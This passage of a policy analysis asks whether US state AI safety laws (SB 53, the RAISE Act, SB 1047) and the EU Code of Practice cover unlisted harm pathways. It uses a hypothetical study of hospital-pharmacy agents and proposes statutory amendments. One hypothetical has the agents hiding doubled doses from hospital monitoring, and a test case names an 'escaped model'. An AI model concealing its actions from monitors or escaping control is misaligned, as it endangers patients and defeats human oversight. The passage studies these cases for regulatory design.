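Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a university team publishes a study of AI agents that manage hospital pharmacies. The agents come from different suppliers but run on the same frontier model, and they exchange messages about shortages. In the simulation, one agent misreads a notice and tells the others that a blood thinner now comes at half its usual strength. The agents double the dose in 40 hospitals, and 70 simulated patients die within two days. The agents hid nothing, and staff could have overridden them at any time.

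This pathway meets the state casualty threshold, and it is probably a single incident because one message set it off. But nobody made a weapon, and no agent committed a listed crime or evaded control. The pathway also fits none of the Code's four specified risks, but the Code's examples for the open identification duty include major accidents and risks to public health.

The dates below depend on these assumptions:

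- The developer has signed the Code's safety chapter and is a large frontier developer under the state laws.
- It placed its current model on the EU market on 15 January 2027 and gave the AI Office the Model Report the same day.
- Its staff read the study on the day it appears.
- It will release its next model on 1 June 2027.
- The FRONTIER Act, or another federal law overriding the states, has not passed.
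- California's legislature acts as quickly as it did on SB 53, so that a bill rewritten in July takes effect the following January.

| Text | Earliest date for assessing the pathway | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 1 March 2027 | The study gives the developer reasonable grounds to think its existing assessment is materially wrong |
| EU Code, if the study does not | Before 1 June 2027 | The next release goes ahead as planned |
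| AI Act, for a company that has not signed | No fixed date; possibly 1 March 2027 | The pathway counts as a systemic risk under the Act |
| SB 53 | 1 January 2028 | The legislature widens the definition in 2027 |
| RAISE Act | 1 January 2028 | The legislature widens the definition in 2027, with effect from the new year |
| RAISE Act, if legislators wait for the office's first report | 1 January 2029 | They amend the law in 2028, with effect from the new year |

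The signatory would have to start work on 1 March, but the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" to update the Model Report. The signatory might also argue that a simulation of 40 hospitals proves little about real ones. That argument is weak if hospitals already use its model in this way and its January assessment never considered agents that talk to each other. It would have to take the study into account before the June release at the latest, though it could still drop the risk at the filter.

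If the company postponed the June release indefinitely, the next fixed date would be 15 July, when the six-monthly update is due, though the exception for unchanged models might remove that deadline too. The framework assessment due by 15 January 2028 would remain, but it might not cover this pathway.

Both state legislatures could act sooner than the dates in the table. California's can pass an urgency statute by a two-thirds vote, which takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, and a New York bill can set its own starting date. To use either option, legislators would have to treat a simulated accident as an emergency. On the ordinary timetable, developers could release models for ten months after the study without a duty under state law to examine the pathway, and if the legislature did nothing, they would never have one.

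Now suppose the study had found that the agents concealed the doubled doses from the hospitals' monitoring systems. The agents would be evading their users' control, so the state definition would cover the pathway on 1 March without any amendment. The developer's duty to assess it would still depend on its framework. If the framework had a threshold for models that evade control, the company would apply it to the June release. If it didn't, an official could already call the framework deficient, but the next step the law requires would be the yearly review, due by 1 January 2028 if the last one took place on 1 January 2027. The company only has to update the framework "as appropriate" and does not have to explain why it left a pathway out.

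Real deaths would speed up the process more in the EU than in California or New York. If 70 patients died and the developer learned on 1 March that its model was involved, it would have to get its first report to the AI Office by 11 March, and other signatories with similar models would have grounds to reopen their own assessments. In California and New York, the deaths would be a critical safety incident only if the errors counted as "loss of control", which is doubtful when staff could have overridden the agents at any time.

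## Choosing between a closed list, a list with a catch-all clause and a severity test alone

A legislature that wants to avoid a ten-month wait like the one after the hospital pharmacy study needs wording that covers new pathways from the day the law takes effect. It could add a catch-all clause to the closed list that both states now use, or delete the list and keep only the severity threshold.

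### The best case for each option

With a closed list, a developer knows before it trains a model which harms it has to look for. If the list includes a "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon", the company needs to hire people who understand pathogens and toxic chemicals, and those people can test the next model too. Because every large developer needs the same expertise, outside laboratories have a reason to build tests that several companies can use. A closed list is also easy to enforce, because an official can compare a company's framework with the statute and see, for example, that the framework omits extortion, without arguing about what the company should have foreseen.

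A severity test alone would cover any foreseeable and material risk above the state thresholds, whatever the model did. Legislators would not have to predict how the harm comes about, so the pesticide accident and the grid error would fall within the definition from the start. But the developer would decide which risks were foreseeable. Before the pesticide vessel burst, a company could say in good faith that nobody there had thought about how factories scale up a chemical process. An official could easily call the accident foreseeable afterwards, but by then it would be too late to assess the risk. A company that had to consider every kind of harm might also spread its staff thinly and test less well for pathogens.

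A list with a catch-all clause keeps specialists working on the named risks and lets an official challenge a company that ignored a serious unnamed one. The clause is hard to word because the developer again decides what it means if it is loose, while a court may limit it to harms very like the listed ones if it refers back to them. A catch-all clause also does less than the Code's open-ended duty to identify risks, because it only widens the set of harms that count.

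### When advance detail is worth its cost

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) gives an economic account of this kind of choice. Kaplow defines a rule as a law whose content the lawmaker works out before people act, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A standard gets its content afterwards, when a court applies words such as "excessive speed" to what somebody did. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards usually cost more to use, because each company must predict how a court would apply them and each court must work out the answer.

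If W is the extra cost of writing the rule, s the cost of applying the standard once, r the cost of applying the rule once, and n the number of times the question arises, the rule is cheaper when

W < n × (s − r)

Suppose a state spends $4 million more on defining a test for dangerous help with pathogens than it would on a general phrase. With only the general phrase, a developer spends $500,000 per model on working out what to test and testing it. With the defined test it spends $300,000. The rule saves money after 20 assessments. (The figures are invented.)

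For these laws, n is the number of assessments, not disasters. A pathogen release may never happen, but every developer has to assess that risk for every new frontier model, so detailed rules on it are probably worth writing. Far fewer models will run hospital pharmacies, so a rule about them would apply less often. A legislature also can't write a rule about the pharmacy pathway until someone has thought of it.

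Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to act as the law intends if they can easily find out what it requires. This favours a list for the known risks even when the list costs slightly more overall.

His case for standards depends on someone later deciding what the standard requires. Under the state laws, a court would do that in a suit brought by the attorney general, and there may never be such a suit. Until a court rules, the developer's own reading stands. The developer also knows far better than the state what it would cost to examine a pathway, so it can call an inconvenient assessment unreasonable and officials will struggle to contradict it.

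Kaplow distinguished how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. The state threshold of "more than fifty people" is as exact as a speed limit, but a definition consisting only of that number and the word "foreseeable" would be mostly a standard, because nobody would know in advance which pathways it required a company to examine.

### SB 1047's fourth category

California's legislature once approved a catch-all clause. SB 1047 passed the Assembly on 28 August 2024 and the Senate a day later. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined "critical harm" through four categories:

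- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon that results in mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model conducts them or gives precise instructions for them
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime requiring at least gross negligence
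- "Other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity" to the first three

A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of an earlier draft paraphrased the last category as "Other comparably severe threats to public safety and security".

Of the twelve test cases, the three specific categories would have covered the pathogen release, both cyberattacks and the investment fraud. The fourth category would probably have added the pesticide accident, the grid error and the drone attack. Each killed at least 80 people, though the bill gave no number for "mass casualties". The chatbot deaths would have been arguable, because the bill had no single-incident condition, but a court would have had to accept that 300 separate suicides harmed *public* safety. The election campaign, the market crash and the concentration of power fit the phrase badly.

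A harm not named in the law would have mattered more under SB 1047 than under SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, take reasonable care to avoid it, and withhold any model that posed such a risk, so a vague category could have made a release illegal. The bill would also have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year. The legislature's summary of that task does not mention critical harm, so the fourth category was probably the bill's main way of dealing with unforeseen harms.

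The best-known objections were to the bill's general breadth. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic told Governor Newsom in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, but that the company was still wary of overly broad enforcement and extensive reporting requirements. Anthropic did not single out the fourth category in that complaint. Some people in online debate did worry about the clause, and one critic argued that a court could easily stretch "other grave harms" to cover things that the bill's defenders thought it excluded.

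Legislators kept the wording but limited its enforcement. An amendment requested by Anthropic allowed the attorney general to sue only when critical harm was imminent or had already happened, according to a commentary from Brookings, a research institute in Washington. Before the change, negligent safety practices would have been enough to sue. The amendment would have weakened the catch-all in particular, because the attorney general could not have sued a company for ignoring an unlisted pathway until the harm was imminent.

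Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection, that it chose models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, was unrelated to its list of harms. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had no catch-all clause in any of the versions compared earlier. It instead names evasion of control, which SB 1047's definition did not mention. New York's original RAISE Act had no catch-all either, so the pathways that only SB 1047's catch-all fourth category would have covered went unassessed.

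### Courts may read a catch-all clause narrowly

When general words follow a list, courts often limit them to things similar to the listed items, a principle called *ejusdem generis* (Latin for "of the same kind"). The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Begay v. United States* (2008), about a federal law that sets a 15-year minimum sentence for certain repeat offenders caught with a gun. The law counted burglary, arson, extortion and crimes using explosives as violent felonies, along with any crime that "otherwise" presented a serious potential risk of injury. Larry Begay's earlier felonies were for drunk driving. The Court accepted that drunk driving is dangerous but held that the clause did not cover it, because the named crimes typically involve purposeful, violent and aggressive conduct.

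This limit applies fully to a disclosure law with civil penalties, because it concerns what words mean, regardless of the size of the penalty. A developer could have argued that SB 1047's three specific categories all involved an attack or a crime, so the fourth, a catch-all, did not cover accidents. There were good answers to this argument, since the crimes included grossly negligent ones, which are often accidents, and the catch-all clause used severity as the point of comparison.

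The argument that a catch-all clause covers only dangers of the same kind as the listed ones would be stronger if the clause were added to the current state list, whose crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft. A drafter can weaken the argument by writing that an unlisted danger need not be of the same kind. California's instruction to construe the act liberally would also weaken it in that state.

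A second difficulty is that the list contains deliberate limits, such as the condition that a cyberattack occur without human oversight. If a catch-all clause covered attacks with human oversight, that condition would no longer exclude anything. Courts usually prefer a reading that gives every word some effect, so they might hold that only the specific item applies to cyberattacks.

### Courts may strike down a vague clause

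In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the repeat-offender clause that had excluded Begay's drunk driving. It held that the clause was unconstitutionally vague because it gave people no fair notice of what it punished and invited arbitrary enforcement. Judges had to imagine the "ordinary case" of a crime, ignoring what the defendant had done, and then decide whether that case was risky enough. The named crimes were too different from one another to help much. The Court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct.

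The comparison with *Johnson* is plausible because assessing a future risk also means imagining events. But the state thresholds specify how much harm is enough, which the clause in *Johnson* did not. They leave open how probable the harm must be, a problem that the undefined words "foreseeable" and "material" already create.

Courts are also more tolerant of vague civil laws, especially those that regulate businesses. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court reasoned that the consequences are less severe and that companies can be expected to read the law and ask officials what it means. Even so, in *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Court set aside rulings against broadcasters, including one that carried fines of about $1.2 million, because the regulator had announced its stricter indecency policy only after the broadcasts.

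Most penalties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act raise few problems of fair notice. A developer that breaks its own framework knew what the framework required, and the ban on false statements has a good-faith exception. The strongest vagueness complaint would come from a company that had to decide, before the 72-hour reporting deadline in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, whether an unusual accident fell under a catch-all clause.

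A catch-all clause is also easier to challenge if it covers speech, because courts apply a stricter vagueness test to laws that restrict speech, and a duty to publish can itself violate the First Amendment. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California upheld an order blocking a state requirement that online businesses report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content. A catch-all clause wide enough to cover election lies would similarly make developers give opinions about speech, so a clause limited to physical danger would be legally safer.

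A catch-all tied closely to its list can survive a vagueness challenge even in criminal law. The federal Analogue Act of 1986 extends the lists of banned drugs to substances with a "substantially similar" chemical structure and effect. In *McFadden v. United States*, decided eight days before *Johnson*, the Supreme Court said that requiring prosecutors to prove the defendant's knowledge eased any concern about vagueness. If a court struck down a catch-all clause, the rest of the definition would probably remain in force, as the named crimes did after *Johnson*.

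### Chemical weapons: a general ban with lists for inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members, combines a general definition with lists. A United Nations draft of the text defines a "toxic chemical" as any chemical, regardless of origin, that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm "through its chemical action on life processes". A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and in suitable types and quantities. Arms-control specialists call this rule the *general purpose criterion*, and the Arms Control Association describes it as the main reason the treaty can stay relevant as circumstances change.

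The treaty's lists, called schedules, instead name the chemicals and precursors (ingredients) to which its verification measures apply. A chemical can therefore be illegal as a weapon without appearing on any schedule. The source for the point about precursors is the treaty text published by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a Swedish disarmament research centre.

In March 2018 somebody used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury, and also poisoned his daughter and two police officers. The treaty's inspectors confirmed the identity of the chemical, which was "unscheduled", according to the decision text published by the Government of Canada. Using it as a weapon was still illegal, so nobody could defend the attack by arguing that the chemical was not on the schedules.

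Adding the agent to the lists took longer, about 27 months from the attack. On 27 November 2019 the member states agreed to put Novichoks and certain carbamates, another class of nerve agents, on Schedule 1, which made them subject to particularly strict declaration and inspection rules, according to Costanzi Research. The change took effect on 7 June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* attributes the update to the agent's appearance in two British towns. UNIDIR (2022), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, asks whether the amendment solved the underlying compliance problems or only masked them for a time.

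The general definition made the new weapon illegal at once, but routine checks were based on the list. A catch-all clause in an AI law could similarly cover a harm pathway without giving any test team or inspector a reason to look for it.

The comparison fails in three ways. The treaty is a prohibition, and a state that holds a nerve agent for use as a weapon knows its own purpose, whereas a developer whose model causes a pesticide accident had no bad purpose to hide. All toxic chemicals cause harm through one mechanism, which a laboratory can check, but a catch-all clause in an AI law has to cover mechanisms that nobody has described. The treaty also has an international inspectorate, which the state laws lack.

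### Drugs: from a list to a general ban

Britain's main drug law, the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, bans substances by listing them. Manufacturers got round it by altering a molecule slightly and selling the result as a "legal high" until the government listed that too. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 added a general ban alongside the lists. From 26 May 2016 it was illegal to produce or supply, for human consumption, any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it", unless the Act exempted it.

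The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compared the situation before and after:

- **Shops:** open sales largely ended, and police identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling the substances.
- **Use:** it fell considerably among adults, mainly those aged 16 to 24, but not significantly among under-16s. In prisons, use of synthetic cannabinoids remained widespread or increased.
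- **Supply:** street dealers became the main source, although shops and the internet remained important for recreational users.
- **New substances:** they kept appearing, on the evidence of a small number of samples.
- **Deaths:** they fell in England and Wales and rose significantly in Scotland.
- **Courts:** defendants argued that nitrous oxide was an exempt medicine, or that nitrous oxide or synthetic cannabinoids were not psychoactive. The courts ruled in every case that the Act applied.

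The Home Office concluded that most of the Act's main aims appeared to have been achieved, though it was judging its own policy and acknowledged that a nationwide ban left no comparison group. Transform's *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), by a campaign group that favours legal regulation of drugs, read the same review as an admission of failure, because the trade had moved to street dealers and the "cat and mouse" game continued. Both are partly right, because the ban removed the argument that a substance was legal if nobody had listed it, but did not stop people inventing new substances.

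The Home Office suggested that manufacturers still had an incentive to avoid the 1971 Act because it carried heavier penalties. The EU Code similarly gives signatories an incentive to argue over where the list ends, because a signatory that places chatbot deaths outside harmful manipulation can then try to exclude them at the filter. A state law that treated listed and unlisted pathways alike would remove that incentive.

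The review also found no evidence that the ban had harmed exempt trades, which suggests that a short list of exemptions can keep a broad definition from covering too much. The three exclusions in the state definition serve the same purpose.

The British experience supports few further conclusions. AI developers do not invent new ways for their models to cause deaths in order to escape SB 53, as chemists designed new drugs to escape the lists. A laboratory can test a seized substance, but a developer with a duty to assess must consider events that may never happen. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, so the Act's success in court does not show how an American court would treat a catch-all clause.

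### Three amendments to the state definition

The wording below amends the definition in AGORA's copy of SB 53. New York's definition would need the same changes with its own numbering. California would also have to amend the same definition in its Labor Code, or its whistleblower rules would keep the old conditions.

1. **Add a catch-all clause.** A new subparagraph (D) would read: "Otherwise acting, or helping a person to act, in a way that endangers public safety or security as gravely as the conduct described in subparagraphs (A) to (C), whether or not the danger is of the same kind."
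2. **Drop "single incident".** The harm would have to arise "from one or more incidents within any 12-month period".
3. **Drop the no-human-oversight condition.** Subparagraph (B) would begin: "Engaging in conduct that is either a cyberattack or, if the conduct had been committed by a human," and continue as before.

The catch-all clause cannot copy SB 1047's wording unchanged. SB 1047 set a separate amount of harm for each category, so "comparable severity" limited the fourth. In the state definition, the severity threshold already applies to every item, so a new item for any harm of comparable severity would add no limit and would make the other three redundant. The draft therefore requires that the model's conduct create a comparable danger, and it keeps SB 1047's limit to public safety and security.

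The table applies each amendment separately, then all three together. The last column deletes the three conduct tests but keeps everything else, including "single incident".

| Case | Current text | Catch-all | Several incidents | Supervised conduct | All three | Severity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pathogen release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Pesticide accident | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
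| 3. Directed cyberattack | No | Arguable | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Unattended cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Unattended fraud | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Arguable |
| 6. Election manipulation | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 7. Grid error | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Drone attack | No | Arguable | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| 9. Market crash | No | No | No | No | No | No |
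| 10. Chatbot-linked suicides | No | No | No | No | Arguable | No |
| 11. Escaped model | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| 12. Concentration of power | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Cases covered** | **2 to 4** | **4 to 8** | **3 to 4** | **3 to 6** | **7 to 9** | **6 to 8** |

The catch-all clause has the largest effect of the three changes. It clearly adds the pesticide accident and the grid error, which no listed item resembles. It only arguably adds the directed cyberattack and the drone attack, because a court could hold that the legislature had already dealt with human-led attacks and chosen to exclude them. Dropping the oversight condition removes most of that argument, so both attacks are clearly covered when a legislature makes all three changes.

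Dropping the oversight condition alone would settle whether the directed cyberattack is covered, but not whether the drone attack is. The model planned the killings and people carried them out, so it is unclear whether the model itself engaged in murder. Adding "or assisting" would resolve the doubt. This amendment would probably burden developers the least, because they could use much the same tests for both kinds of cyberattack.

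Dropping "single incident" settles only the fraud case and has the most awkward side effects. If unrelated criminals used the same model for 20,000 unsupervised thefts of $50,001 each in one year, the total would pass $1 billion and a developer would have to assess ordinary online crime as a catastrophic risk. The duty to report would begin with the theft that took the total over the threshold, which the developer might have no way of identifying. Limiting the change to "related incidents" would avoid both problems, but whether the fraud is covered might become arguable again, and ten strangers who each released a pathogen would probably not be covered.

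A severity test alone covers almost as many cases as all three amendments combined, with far fewer words. If it also counted several incidents within 12 months together, the fraud and the suicides would clearly qualify and the test would cover eight to nine cases. But neither a severity test nor a catch-all clause covers the election campaign, the market crash or the concentration of power, because their harms are not casualties or property damage under the state laws. A legislature that wants developers to assess those pathways has to add new kinds of harm to the threshold.

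### Would an open duty produce only boilerplate?

Developers could easily comply with any of the broader versions by publishing a long list of harms, stating that they had considered each one and found it immaterial, and reusing the same text for the next model. Specialists have tests for listed risks such as help with pathogens, and the results can embarrass a company, but most unlisted risks have no agreed test, so a vague assessment of them is hard to disprove.

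American securities law shows that the worry about generic disclosures is realistic. Listed companies have had to describe their main risks in annual reports since 2005, and many gave warnings that could apply to almost any business. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission kept the rule but required companies to put generic risks under a separate heading at the end and summarise any risk section longer than 15 pages.

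Boilerplate about an unlisted pathway is still more useful than no statement. Under the catch-all clause, a company's claim to have assessed industrial accidents would be a statement about catastrophic risk, so the ban on false or misleading statements would apply to it. After an accident, the attorney general could ask for the analysis behind the claim. A company that had none would find it hard to show that the claim was reasonable, and the prospect of being asked gives its staff some reason to do the analysis beforehand.

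Developers can also answer a closed list with boilerplate, for example by stating that a model gives no expert-level help with weapons without explaining how they know. They are less likely to give empty answers when someone reads them and can ask for more detail. The EU's AI Office can test a model itself, while California's Office of Emergency Services cannot order a test, so the boilerplate objection is stronger against a catch-all clause in California than against the Code's open identification duty.

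The drafter can ask for details that are hard to copy from one release to the next. The statute could, for example, require each large developer to name the five most serious unlisted pathways to harm it considered for each model, the evidence it relied on, and the person who decided whether to test further. Five is arbitrary, and some companies would choose five easy ones. But an official or a competitor could see if a developer whose model runs electricity grids had left out grid failure.
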